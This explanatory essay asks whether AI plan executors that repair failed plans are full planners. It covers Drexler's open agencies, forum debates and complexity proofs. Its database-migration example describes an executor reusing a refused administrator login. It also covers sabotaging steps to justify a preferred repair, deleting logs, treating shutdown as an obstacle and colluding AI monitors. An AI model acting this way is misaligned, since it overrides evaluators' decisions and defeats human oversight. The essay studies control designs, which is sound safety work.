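# Whether competence at repairing plans makes an AI executor a full planner

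## Planning, executing and repairing a plan

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A planner finds such sequences, and an executor carries them out step by step. One system can do both, but some designs for safer AI use separate systems, with an evaluator (a person or another system) that judges each plan before the executor acts on it. Because plans go wrong during execution, designers often let the executor repair them. Critics of the separation reply that an executor able to repair any plan is already a planner. Whether they are right depends largely on what planning, executing and repairing consist of.

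### Planning as search

The usual way of stating a planning problem goes back to STRIPS, a program that Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described at the Stanford Research Institute. In the simplest modern version the problem has four parts: a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. A state is just the collection of facts that are true at some moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. If a state s contains all the preconditions of an action a, then performing a produces the new state

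s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) is the set of facts that the action makes false and add(a) the set that it makes true. A plan solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and all the goal facts hold at the end.

Suppose a company wants to move its main database from an old server to a new one and gives the job to a software agent. A planner has proposed six steps, and the company's evaluators have approved them.

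| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database | Old server is running | A backup exists |
| 2. Create an empty database on the new server | New server is running | New database exists |
| 3. Freeze the old database | A backup exists | Old database is frozen; staff can no longer save changes |
| 4. Copy the data with the copying tool | New database exists; old database is frozen | Data is on the new server |
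| 5. Compare the two copies | Data is on the new server; old database is frozen | Copies match |
| 6. Point the company's software at the new server | Copies match | Software uses the new server; staff can save changes again |

In the starting state, both servers are running and staff can save changes. The goal is that the company's software uses the new server, that the copies match and that staff can save changes.

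A planner has to find this plan among the alternatives. If the agent can choose from twenty commands at each point, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, sequences of six commands, and nearly all of them are useless. Search means comparing possible sequences by their predicted results. Good planners rule out most candidates early, for instance by recognizing that nothing can make "copies match" true until the data has arrived. A full planner succeeds for any starting state and any goal in its domain whenever a plan exists, which is a much stronger property than being able to plan this one move.

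To search for a plan, the planner has to predict what each command would do without running it. The information it uses to make these predictions is its world model. (The STRIPS paper uses "world model" more narrowly, to mean a description of one state, but the wider sense is now common.) In the database case, the world model is little more than the table above, extended to all twenty commands. In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) count prediction as a requirement of planning and complain that their field has concentrated on faster search when poor predictions were the larger problem. They argue that models built from preconditions and effects are often too abstract to be very useful to a system that must act.

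At step four, the agent starts the copying tool, which stops with an error. The tool runs under its own account, and that account lacks permission to read the payroll table. The planner's world model contained no fact about who may read payroll. Its search made no mistake, and the plan was correct according to that model.

*Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) describes two ways a plan can fail during execution. The world can differ from what the planner expected, or the goals can change. The failed copy is an example of the first. By the time it happens, step three has frozen the old database, so nobody in the company can save work until the move is finished or undone.

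### What an executor can do about a failed step

The division between planner and executor is nearly as old as the field. In the robot system that Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe, STRIPS produced the plan and a second program, PLANEX, supervised its execution. PLANEX could rerun parts of the plan if that was enough to recover. Otherwise, it passed the new state to STRIPS, which searched for actions leading back to a point from which the old plan could continue. PLANEX needed no search of its own because it could always call STRIPS.

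An executor that cannot call the planner, or is not allowed to, has to respond by itself. Some responses leave it more continuations to choose from than others.

An executor has the least freedom when its only possible continuation is to retry the failed step, perhaps after waiting. It needs to know almost nothing about databases to do this. In the example, retrying works if someone granted the missing permission this morning and the change takes an hour to take effect. Otherwise the tool will keep failing, however many times the agent runs it.

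An executor with slightly more freedom may substitute an alternative from a prewritten list. *Blended Planning and Acting* (Nau, Ghallab and Traverso, 2015) sketches an engine that works this way. Its library contains methods, each with a task, the conditions under which the method applies and a short program for doing the task. When a method fails, the engine picks another that it has not yet tried and that applies in the current circumstances. It cannot simply return to the state before the failure, as a planner can when a line of search fails, because its actions have already changed the world. The library's author did the difficult reasoning in advance, and the executor only checks conditions. A substitute can achieve the effect listed for the broken step and still make a later step fail. Suppose the database agent's list contains "load the backup onto the new server" as an alternative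 to copying. The backup dates from before the freeze, so it lacks whatever staff saved between steps one and three, and the comparison in step five will fail.

An executor with even more freedom may insert new steps. It looks for actions that make the missing condition true and then resumes at step four. Finding these actions is a small planning problem, with the present state as the start and "the copying tool can read payroll" as the goal. The executor might request permission from the owner of the payroll data, wait for approval, copy the data, and give up the permission afterwards. Or it might log in with an administrator account, whose password is stored in a settings file on the old server, and grant the permission itself.

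Finally, the executor may replan, dropping the rest of the old plan and searching for any route from the current state to the goal. It could unfreeze the old database, set up a link that mirrors every change to the new server, and switch over at the weekend. It could also do all the remaining work from the administrator account.

Plan repair usually means changing a failed or failing plan so that it reaches its goal while keeping some of the old plan. Replanning need not keep any of it, although the new plan may happen to resemble the old one. In practice the choice is often a matter of habit. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) observes that some deployed agents retry a fixed number of times and others plan afresh after every disturbance. Tewari also counts giving up the goal or handing the problem to a human as a further option. Stopping to ask needs less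 freedom than any of the repairs, except perhaps a retry. For the database agent, it would mean messaging an engineer and leaving the database frozen until the engineer answers.

One reason to prefer repair to replanning is that people may already have checked the old plan, and a repaired plan leaves them less to recheck. Fox and colleagues count the actions that appear in one plan but not the other, and call the new plan stable if the count is low. The count does not depend on what the actions are. In the database case, asking the payroll owner adds three actions (request, wait, hand back) and using the administrator account adds two (log in, grant), so using the administrator account counts as the more stable repair.

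It is also the one that the company has already refused. Before approving the six steps, the evaluators had rejected a plan that used the administrator account, because that account can read and delete everything on both servers, including the logs that would show how it had been used. The executor may not know this, since an approved plan does not normally include a record of the rejected alternatives. If the executor now searches with the same commands towards the same goal, it is quite likely to find the rejected idea again, just as the planner did, because the idea is short and it works. Nothing in the preconditions and effects marks it as worse than the polite request, unless somebody has added a fact about authorization to the model.

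How much thinking is left to the executor also depends on how coarse the plan is. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of the car terminal in the port of Bremen, which has more than 120,000 storage places but whose operation fits a plan of six abstract actions: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver. That plan is easy to write by hand, but it is hard to turn "store" into particular movements of particular cars while ships arrive late and storage areas fill up. They therefore distinguish an executor in the narrow sense, which only drives the machinery, from an "actor", which keeps refining and repairing its plans as long as it acts. Their definition of planning covers both making a plan and repairing one. This is reasonable terminology, but it doesn't determine how much ability a given repair takes, since rerunning a command and redesigning the whole move could both count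 as repairs.

### Drexler's open agencies

The best-known proposal for keeping the roles apart is *The Open Agency Model* (2023) by Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler proposes organizing capable AI systems more like an institution. Much of the older writing on AI risk instead imagines a single agent that forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and acts on them, so that humans face a powerful and perhaps deceptive opponent. In Drexler's proposal, generative models, such as large language models, receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, most of which will go unused. Other systems compare and criticize the plans. Separate task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under schedules and budgets, while independent monitors watch the results and guide revisions.

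The follow-up post *Role Architectures* (2023) states more definitely that humans make the choices, while AI systems support them with evaluations and explanations. It also says more about the executor, which, like the other systems, works on bounded episodes with designated inputs and possible actions. No single proposal, evaluation or action should carry high stakes. Drexler's later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the same outline and describes execution as bounded tasks for specialized systems "with defined authority and resources".

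Drexler expects several kinds of safety from this. The systems that carry out a plan must be able to understand it, so humans may be able to understand it too, and they have good reason to reject a plan that is badly explained. A model that takes its goal from a prompt has no standing goal to defend when someone changes the prompt. A task with a deadline and a budget gives a model less reason to gather power than an open-ended ambition does. Because plans are carried out in steps that people can review, people can catch a mistake before it grows. The design is meant to tolerate faults, which matters because Drexler assumes that its components will usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious errors.

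The proposal is for large undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions follow one another quickly. Moving a database falls somewhere in between, because people can read and approve the plan in advance, but there is also a stage at which every hour of delay costs money.

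The posts are less specific about repair. Monitoring and evaluation are supposed to guide the revision of plans, and *Role Architectures* lists updating a plan as a role alongside proposing and enacting it. On a strict reading, the failed copy goes back to the evaluators whatever the agent thinks of it, but a looser reading would include small fixes in the executor's designated set of actions. Neither post specifies how small a fix must be to count as part of carrying out the plan, so the administrator login might qualify because it takes only two commands.

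### Ability, permission and aim

In Drexler's proposal, arbitrarily capable models could in principle fill any of the roles, so the executor need not be less intelligent than the planner. Drexler warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". To see what the proposal depends on, it helps to distinguish what an executor can do, what it is permitted to do and what it aims at.

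An executor's ability covers whatever it could bring about if it tried, given its knowledge, search capacity and tools. If an agent produces the administrator fix when an engineer asks for every possible way around the error, it is able to find that fix, even if it would never use it unasked.

Permission takes two forms, which can conflict. Access controls determine which commands the computers will accept, while rules and approvals determine which commands the agent should give. The copying tool can't access payroll, although nobody decided to leave payroll out of the move. The administrator password works, but the evaluators have refused permission to use the account. A list of allowed repairs, or repair vocabulary, can likewise be a line in the agent's instructions or a filter that blocks everything else. The filter protects much better against an executor inclined to ignore instructions.

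An executor's aim is the result that its choices steer towards. The database agent might aim to carry out the approved plan and report any trouble, to have the database on the new server by tonight by whatever route, or to get administrator access for some purpose of its own. An agent with either the second or the third aim will probably log in as administrator this evening, so the company could not tell from the login alone which of the two it has. The second aim involves no malice, because the agent still pursues the goal that the company gave it and has lost only the evaluators' reasons for preferring one route over another.

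None of the three determines the others. A very able executor can be restricted by a filter that allows only "retry" and "ask", while a much less able one with the administrator password can delete both copies of the data by accident. Drexler's design allows the executor any level of ability and relies on bounded permissions, modest aims and repeated review for safety. Showing that repair requires a planner's ability would therefore not directly refute it. That finding would be a much stronger objection to a design that depended on the executor being unable to think of using the administrator account.

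## The argument and the replies to it, as people have stated them

The objection to separate roles combines claims that different authors made over about thirty-five years, mostly without the others in mind. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Real plans fail in ways that nobody listed in advance.
2. A useful executor must repair such failures.
3. Repairing arbitrary failures takes a planner's world model and a planner's search.
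4. So a useful executor is a full planner.
5. So keeping the executor separate from the planner adds little safety.

The argument depends heavily on the word "arbitrary". An executor that can repair any failure of any plan can also plan from nothing, because someone could give it a worthless plan for a new goal and let it repair that plan. If "arbitrary" is weakened to "common", the fourth step no longer follows, because engineers can write repairs for common failures in advance and the executor only has to recognize which one applies. A database agent that can handle a full disk, a dropped connection and an expired password would be useful on most nights without being a planner.

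The fifth step has a different gap, because it needs the premise that separation protects people only by keeping the executor incapable. Critics seldom state that premise, and Drexler's design does not rely on it.

### Failures that nobody listed

In the late 1980s several researchers hoped to avoid planning during execution altogether. They would work out beforehand what an agent should do in every situation and store the answers in a table, known as a universal plan. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that the table would be far too large. Suppose the agent observes n yes-or-no facts and every combination of them can occur. Then there are 2ⁿ situations, and with a on-off controls there are

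(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

different tables. An engineer might hope to compress the table into a circuit of g logic gates, but at most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits of that size exist. For the circuits to be as numerous as the tables, g has to grow exponentially with n. Thirty facts already give more than a billion situations.

The count concerns the typical table, and the table that somebody needs may be much simpler than that. Ginsberg admits this possibility. A sensor might even report "take action 1 now", although in that case the sensor has done the planning. The reason for expecting real tasks to be complicated comes from a story about a person who is stacking two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After the second time, the person might carry both blocks at once, or place the second block first, or lock the baby in the bathroom. Which of these is sensible depends on where the baby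 is and whose baby it is, and a table about blocks has no entry for either. (The bathroom would solve the problem with the blocks and is still a questionable repair.)

Ginsberg's conclusion is narrower than the article's title suggests. It rules out storing a response to every situation, but not preparing for "all the reasonably likely contingencies". When something less likely happens, the agent must either replan or accept the limits its designers built in. This supports the claim that any list will omit some failures, but gives no reason to think that a useful executor must handle them all.

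The longer the task, the less likely a list of prewritten repairs is to cover every failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the list covers 95 percent of failures and that failures are independent. If five failures occur, the probability that the list covers them all is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. With fifty failures, it is about 8 percent. An executor that handles only common failures can therefore be adequate for moving a database but nearly useless for a year-long project.

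Even then, the executor can hand the problem back instead of making the repair itself, as PLANEX did when it returned control to STRIPS. The second step, that a useful executor must repair unlisted failures, therefore depends on how much harm waiting does. It is plausible while the company's staff cannot save their work, but much less so where a building site can stand idle until Monday.

### Plans that need a capable reader

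Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, came closer than anyone else of that period to the third step. They contrast two ways an executor can use a plan. It can run the plan as a computer runs a program, performing the listed actions, checking the conditions the planner specified, and returning control to the planner if it gets into trouble. Or it can follow the plan as a person follows spoken directions, using it as one resource among others while continually deciding what to do.

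Their example of following directions is a walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. Three people who did not know the area found the way from one sentence of directions. The sentence mentioned Essex Street, which has no sign near that corner. It included an instruction to go left up a hill, although they first had to go a little to the right to get round a fence. A program that left out this detour would have failed there. The sentence also included an instruction to take the first right, and they had to understand that a driveway or a parking lot did not count.

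Agre and Chapman argue that an executor needs a new plan whenever following the old one stops being sensible, and that this is "a grave problem" if the executor is less smart and knowledgeable than its planner. Noticing that the old plan no longer makes sense can itself take knowledge. If someone goes to the kitchen to fetch a pen, a closed door is easy to detect as an obstacle. A pen on a desk just outside the kitchen makes the rest of the trip pointless, even though no precondition of the plan has failed. They also dislike calling the planner only after a breakdown, which they compare to steering a car only once it has hit something.

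However, their capable reader doesn't always need search. Agre and Chapman built a program, Pengi, to play a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. Pengi makes no plans and runs no simulations. It looks for arrangements on the screen that suggest an action, such as a cube lined up with a bee, and switches to another course of action when circumstances change. They report that it plays a decent game but does silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for. Ginsberg thought such designs were reasonable for video games but too inflexible for tasks where more thinking should produce a better result. The examples therefore give more support to the claim that coping with surprises takes knowledge than to the claim that it takes a planner's search. Later authors tried to prove versions of both claims.

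Another difficulty is that capable readers interpret instructions freely, which Agre and Chapman present as a strength. They videotaped pairs of people playing cooperative arcade games. A player told to turn left might first turn right to kill a monster, and nobody thought that the player had disobeyed. In one game a player said not to go below a certain line. Later everyone went below it, though nobody had withdrawn the instruction, because they all understood that it was time to attack the monsters there. This worked because the players saw the same screen and knew the same dangers. Nobody has told the database agent why the evaluators refused the administrator account. If it reads its instructions as freely as the players did, it may decide that the refusal was meant for ordinary circumstances and doesn't apply when the database is frozen.

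### The exchange about siloes

The best-known recent version of the objection comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. In a July 2022 post about other people's research plans, Soares has an "Imaginary Eric" propose dividing AI into separate services, none of which pursues long-term goals of its own. Soares replies that either the services miss what makes intelligence useful, or there will be "enough AGI in one of your siloes" to bring back the whole alignment problem. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system with the full range of human abilities. The alignment problem is getting such a system to aim at what people intend.) Soares was not writing about plan repair, and the post predates Drexler's open agency posts. Soares also warns that the imaginary speakers may misrepresent the real people.

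David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and later became a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, brought the passage into the debate on open agencies. In December 2022 davidad published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* and posted likely questions, with answers, in the comments. One question was how davidad would respond to Soares, and the passage about siloes appears below it, labelled as "Nate" replying to Drexler. Soares wrote those words in July, but davidad left out the opening "So mostly", which had softened the claim a little. As a joke, davidad also posted an enthusiastic comment by "GPT-3.5-Nate", a language model prompted with Soares's criticisms of related ideas. When Drexler answered the passage about siloes, he credited it to "GTP-Nate", apparently confusing it with the joke comment. A reader of the thread could easily but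 wrongly conclude that a language model had made up the objection.

In reply to Soares, davidad holds that one silo does contain enough AGI, the one that works out the engineering in the second step of the design. People would direct it by writing a formal specification of acceptable outcomes, and software would check proposed policies against that specification and a formal model of the world. A commenter summarizing part of the plan expects the resulting policy to be highly capable too, but to come with a proof that it does its task and then shuts down. An executor running such a policy could have any level of capability, because the proof would already cover its repairs.

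The method's weak point is the model. The database move failed because of a fact about payroll permissions that was missing from the model, so a proof about the modelled servers would not have covered it. This is why davidad wants models to state a range of possibilities wherever the facts are unknown, so that a proof has to hold across the range. Another commenter doubted that the method could show even a robot factory to be safe. davidad does not offer it as a permanent solution, and agrees that the design avoids the central problem if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could defer forever.

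Drexler denies making the assumption that Soares attacks. In his words, "there's no assumption that intelligence must be limited". He claims that capable systems will find it hard to conspire under conditions that designers can easily create. If so, Soares's choice between useless and dangerous services leaves out a third possibility, in which the components are powerful and nobody fully trusts any of them, but the system as a whole is still fairly safe. Soares could answer that a powerful component with the wrong aim is dangerous wherever it is in the system. That worry is greatest for the executor, since it is the component that can change things on the servers.

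### Obstacles, aims and prompts

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, gives a more general reason to expect trouble from systems that cope with failure. Obstacles keep arising during long tasks, so a system that completes them is probably a "robust generalist wrench-remover", which returns to its target whatever goes wrong. Soares says that such a system "wants" its target in a purely behavioral sense. The target may differ from the one its designers intended, and the system would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to remove.

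In an earlier comment, Soares had explained why the planner can't do all this thinking beforehand. A plan for a program of biological experiments would need a branch for every possible result and everything learned from it, and there would soon be too many branches to write down. Any workable plan must therefore include an instruction to run a reasoner during execution, or else the planner must continually receive new observations and choose each action in turn. In *dxu's shortform*, dxu, a pseudonymous contributor to the same forum, argued that a system works from a goal when the outcome is simpler to describe than equivalent rules for the steps leading to it. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. As tasks get longer, the possible routes multiply and searching for a way to reach the outcome tends to work better than rules, although dxu adds that a system with limited computing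 power does best with a mixture of the two. dxu considers it an open question at what point search overtakes rules.

Evaluators approve some routes to an outcome and refuse others. An executor that works only from the outcome keeps the last line of the approved plan but loses the earlier steps and what the evaluators refused.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, objected in the comments to Soares's 2023 post. He argued that language models can already suggest ways around obstacles to any goal that someone names. To test whether a system that is good at finding actions that lead to X also wants X, he proposed asking it for actions that lead to Y and seeing whether it still pursues X. If it switches to Y, people can control what it wants by changing the prompt, and the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people lacking that control. Christiano expected more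 capable systems to want things, particularly reward or something that went along with reward in training, but saw no special connection between wanting things and doing long tasks. Another participant replied that a system steered by its prompt still wants things in Soares's sense, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question.

Christiano's point is a good answer to the fear that a capable executor will resist correction. If the database agent is the kind he describes, it will stop when the engineers tell it to. But his point doesn't help much with the refused route. Suppose the prompt says to have the new server running by tonight. An agent that follows this prompt faithfully will look for ways around the copying error, and the administrator login is one of them. The company keeps full control over the goal, but the evaluators lose their say over the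 means.

A later review of Soares's post mentions that a system can want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the second want can outweigh the first when they conflict. This remedy suits the executor better, and would mean that it treats the limits of its authority as part of the job.

### How a rejected plan comes back

The database example shows fairly precisely when repair defeats the evaluators. Twenty commands make only 400 two-command sequences, so a search for a way to give the copying tool access to payroll will soon reach the administrator login. A request to the payroll owner might also work, but the owner might not answer tonight, and a search that ranks options by speed and certainty will select the login.

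The agent's ability to find the login undoes the evaluators' decision only if the agent can get the administrator password, chooses its repair by the result alone, and is free to act without a new review. The executor's ability to plan therefore does not by itself show that separation adds little. Separation would fail if all three conditions held, and many companies would meet them without noticing.

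Telling the agent what the evaluators refused would help, but the refusal is hard to write down. Suppose the company adds a fact to the agent's model, "administrator access approved", makes it a precondition of the login, and gives the agent no command that makes it true. The search will no longer return the login, but it might return a plan to run the copying tool under the backup program's account, which can also read everything on the old server. The evaluators refused the administrator account because it could read and delete too much. Most of that reason applies to the backup account too, but the new precondition doesn't cover it. An executor given the reason, rather than a forbidden command, could at least recognize the similarity. But an executor that was looking for wide access for its own purposes would learn from the same explanation which accounts to seek.

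Even a badly separated executor is an improvement on a single agent that plans and acts without evaluators. The single agent might use the administrator account on every run, while the executor uses it only when something fails. But the executor then tends to take refused routes on the worst nights, when people are in a hurry and least able to check. And if original plans are reviewed but repairs are not, an executor with its own aim has a reason to let steps fail. It could start the copying tool with a setting it knows is wrong, then repair the damage by the route it preferred from the start.

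### What separation can do with a capable executor

If the executor can plan as well as the planner can, separation has to work by other means, most importantly independent judgment before action. This judgment can cover repairs as well as plans if the executor submits each repair as a proposal. The evaluators then only have to judge that proposal, not search through hundreds of sequences. Drexler thinks that people can leave the process behind a proposal partly opaque as long as the proposal itself is clear. But a repair that the executor both invents and performs never becomes a proposal, so it is the only planning in the arrangement that nobody else needs to understand. Submitting every repair for approval would cause delays, so the company might let the agent retry by itself and require approval for anything that involves a new account.

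Limiting access works even against an executor that has thought of every possible repair. An agent that knows the administrator login would help still can't use it if the password isn't on any machine the agent can read. This protection depends on people storing passwords carefully, and in the example someone had left the password in a settings file on the old server. Limiting information is less straightforward. Drexler suggests that systems given one part of a problem often don't need to know the wider circumstances. An agent that knows nothing about payroll is less likely to misuse it, but also less likely to see that it should ask the payroll owner.

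Short tasks change what the executor is trying to achieve. The company could give step four to an agent whose whole assignment is to run the copying tool and report the result within twenty minutes. An error message would then be an acceptable outcome, not an obstacle to meeting tonight's deadline. A participant in the discussion of Soares's 2023 post described a similar idea for training. While an AI worked on a six-month project, a person would review one hour of its work at a time and rate how promising that hour's actions looked. An AI trained this way seems more likely to aim at convincing the reviewer than at achieving the distant result. That has its own dangers, and the AI may do worse on the project. Dividing the work into short tasks also means that a person or system the evaluators can watch connects the tasks and does the wider replanning.

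Finally, people can compare the log with an approved plan. If the plan has six steps and the log shows a login that belongs to none of them, a simple program can flag it. A single agent that makes up its plan as it goes also leaves a log, but there is no earlier plan to compare it with. The comparison works only if the agent cannot edit the log. The administrator account could delete the logs on both servers, so the company would have to keep a copy somewhere else.

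These protections don't require a stupid executor, but they depend on people applying them to repairs and on the evaluators and monitors not siding with the executor.

### Whether capable systems would collude

The evaluators and monitors may be AI systems too, and critics of designs like Drexler's often say that highly intelligent systems would cooperate against the people who set them to watch each other. Drexler answers that collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know that the others are in the same position. He says designers can avoid these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, restricting the channels between them, and having each system make single decisions without memory of earlier ones. If collusion works only when every system joins, one critic that reports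 a bad plan is enough to stop it. Drexler even says that deliberate diversity "can almost guarantee" that AI systems will fail to align with each other.

Drexler argues that some arrangements prevent collusion, against people who hold that none can. Describing an arrangement that would fail therefore does not refute his claim. Some commenters found this standard unhelpful, because developers have to choose among arrangements they can actually build and care how likely those are to fail.

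Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, restated the opposing view in reply, arguing that if twenty systems much smarter than their overseers can all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it is rash to assume that the overseers can make them betray each other. The systems could predict one another's reasoning, and people could not join in because they can't make such predictions. Drexler wanted something like a theorem before anyone dismissed a promising approach on these grounds. Yudkowsky replied that a formal proof was unlikely, since some possible set of twenty systems would certainly behave as Drexler hoped, and the hard part was to get such a set from present training methods. Yudkowsky also objected to AI watchdogs on practical grounds, because a system that looks for deception in other systems has to think about minds and deception. It might be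 safer to build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about anything else.

Drexler's case convinces davidad for large, carefully designed groups of systems, but davidad agrees with Yudkowsky about two systems that face each other without constraints. In that case, davidad expects the probability of collusion to approach certainty as the systems become more capable. A company with one executor and one AI evaluator is uncomfortably close to the two-system case.

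It may be closer still if both are copies of the same model. Drexler points out that language models can play different roles in one system, so it is easy to fill every role with one model given different prompts. A critic objected that copies have little reason to betray each other, and Drexler accepts that for some purposes a designer must count several copies as one source of information. In the database case, the copies would not need to cooperate. If the executor finds the administrator login a reasonable way to get staff working again, a copy that reviews the repair may agree.

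## Proofs that repairing any failure is as hard as planning

The third step of the argument, that repairing arbitrary failures takes a planner's abilities, has so far rested on examples such as the walk to the subway and the baby among the blocks. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, have proved part of this step for STRIPS planning problems.

### What a reduction proves

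A reduction from task A to task B is a quick way of translating every problem of kind A into a problem of kind B with the same answer. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling*, uses the example of coloring the points of a network red, green or blue so that no two linked points share a color. A logical formula can state that every point has one of the three colors and that the two ends of a link are never both red, both green or both blue. The formula has a solution exactly when the network has such a coloring, so a fast program for solving formulas can also be used to color networks fast. Solving formulas is therefore at least as hard as coloring. Showing that coloring is at least as hard as solving formulas would take a translation in the other direction.

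A proof that repair is at least as hard as planning must translate planning problems into repair problems. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) define a repair problem as an old planning problem, a plan that solves it, a new problem with the same facts and actions but possibly a different starting state or goal, and a number k. The task is to decide whether some plan solves the new problem while keeping at least k steps of the old plan.

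Any planning problem can be turned into a repair problem by making the old plan empty and setting k to zero. An empty plan is a legitimate old plan because it solves any problem whose goal already holds. Every plan keeps at least zero steps of an empty plan, so the repair question becomes whether the new problem has a plan. A system that can repair every failed plan is therefore a full planner. This makes the earlier point about repairing a worthless plan exact. If the failed plan for the database move is empty, the executor has to come up with all six steps itself.

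Nebel and Koehler treat this as an almost immediate consequence of the definitions. The proof depends on no unproved assumption, though it does feel a little like a trick. Even if engineers allow only a simple kind of action, repair with those actions is still at least as hard as planning with them.

Tom Bylander had already proved that planning in general is PSPACE-complete. This means that planning problems can be solved with a modest amount of memory, and that every other problem solvable with modest memory can be translated into a planning problem.

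A halving procedure in Rintanen's tutorial shows why the memory needed is modest. With thirty facts there are about a billion states, and no plan needs more steps than that, since a longer one would visit some state twice. To check whether a plan of at most 2³⁰ steps leads from one state to another, the procedure tries every state as the halfway point and checks whether each half can be done in at most 2²⁹ steps. After thirty halvings, it only has to check whether a single action is enough. It has to remember only about thirty halfway points at a time, although it may run for an extremely long time.

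The translation in the other direction turns a computer into a planning problem. Each possible symbol in each memory cell becomes a fact, and each rule by which the machine changes its memory becomes an action. The input is the starting state, and the goal is for the machine to accept it. A plan then exists exactly when the machine would accept. A planner that solves every planning problem can therefore answer any question that a computer with modest memory can answer.

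Nebel and Koehler show that their repair problem is also PSPACE-complete. Repair needs no more memory than planning, because a program can pick the old steps to keep and then check the new plan one action at a time, storing only the current state.

### Plans that are nearly right

An executor starts with a plan that people have checked, and usually only a little has gone wrong. One might hope that small failures would therefore take little reasoning to repair.

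Nebel and Koehler tested this hope by letting the old and new problems differ in only one fact of the goal. For the proof, given in their appendix, they imagine a repairer that handles every such change. They start with an empty goal and an empty plan, add the facts of the real goal one at a time, and have the repairer adjust the plan after each addition. This takes only as many repairs as there are facts in the goal, so if each repair were fast, planning from scratch would be fast too.

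The database move has three goal facts. Suppose the first one added is that staff can save changes. This already holds, so the plan stays empty. The second is that the copies match. To achieve it, the repairer has to invent the backup, the new database, the freeze, the copying and the comparison. It also has to invent a way to let staff save changes again, because the freeze undoes the first goal. Adding the third fact, that the company's software uses the new server, takes at most a small adjustment, so nearly all of the planning happens in the second repair. The proof shows only that one-fact repairs can't all be easy.

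The proof does not depend on how much of the old plan the repairer keeps, so the result also holds for a repairer that may discard every old step. Nebel and Koehler measure running time against the size of the planning problem and ignore the length of the old plan. Otherwise, a repairer given an enormously long plan could look efficient just because its running time was reasonable for an input that long.

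When a plan fails during execution, usually the current state differs from what the planner expected and the goal is unchanged. Nebel and Koehler note that their theorems also apply when a single fact in the starting state changes. Liberatore's *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* gives a separate, very simple proof of this for planners that adapt stored solutions to earlier problems.

Suppose the company also owns a tool that performs the entire database move with one command, provided its license is valid, and the stored plan is to run that tool. If the license lapses and the agent has no command that can renew it, only one fact has changed, but the stored plan is useless and the agent must plan the whole move. A proof can add such a tool to any planning problem, as a single command that makes every goal fact true. Repair after one changed fact is therefore PSPACE-complete.

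Liberatore then changes the rules so that no command except running the tool works while the license is valid. Running the tool is then the only plan the company could have stored, so it could not have done better by storing a more instructive one.

The example is artificial, and the failed copy in the database case is easier to repair. One missing permission stops that plan too, but most of the old steps remain useful, and two or three new ones fix it. The proofs rule out a guarantee that small differences always need only small repairs.

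Liberatore also has a more encouraging result for cases where the company stores more than a plan and at most a fixed number of facts can change. With thirty facts, of which at most two differ from the expected starting state, there are only 466 possible situations. Someone can work out in advance which of them still have a solution and store the answers, along with the plans where these are short. Evaluators could even read them all. With up to ten changes, there are about 53 million situations. Liberatore proves that if the number of changes has no fixed limit, no stored data of reasonable size makes planning fast in general. The proof relies on an assumption that also appears in the dispute over universal plans.

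### The price of keeping approved steps

Keeping as many approved steps as possible, which spares the evaluators some rechecking, sounds like the modest option for an executor. Nebel and Koehler show that it can be the harder one. There are kinds of planning problem that a fast method solves from scratch, but for which finding a plan that keeps a required number of old steps is NP-complete. (NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete ones are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them.)

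The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the choice of which steps of the old plan to keep. A host is deciding which guests to invite, subject to conditions such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". Each guest has two cards on the table, marked "comes" and "stays away". In the old plan, the host throws away all the cards and then turns on several switches. The new goal is to have the switches on, a status for every guest and every condition met. Once all the switches are on, the host may give a guest a status if either of that guest's cards is still there, and may mark a condition as met if a card that satisfies it is still there.

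Planning from scratch is easy. The host throws nothing away, turns on the switches and ticks off everything, using both of Anna's cards if necessary. The rules allow Anna to both come and stay away.

But suppose the repair may drop only as many old steps as there are guests. Each guest needs at least one surviving card, so the host must use every permitted drop to remove one throwing-away step per guest, which leaves each guest with exactly one card. Choosing which steps to drop is then the same as choosing the guest list, and the repair succeeds only if that list satisfies all the conditions. With fifty guests there are about 10¹⁵ lists. The host can't avoid this by turning on the switches earlier, because turning on each switch early would force the host to drop the old step that turned it on, and there is one more switch than steps the host may drop.

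This extra difficulty appears even if the new goal adds only one fact to the old one. It doesn't change the complexity class when planning is already NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, because choosing which steps to keep is then just one more choice among many. Nebel and Koehler also prove that finding the largest reusable part of a plan is as hard as planning. An executor therefore can't, in general, quickly determine which approved steps can be kept before working out the new ones.

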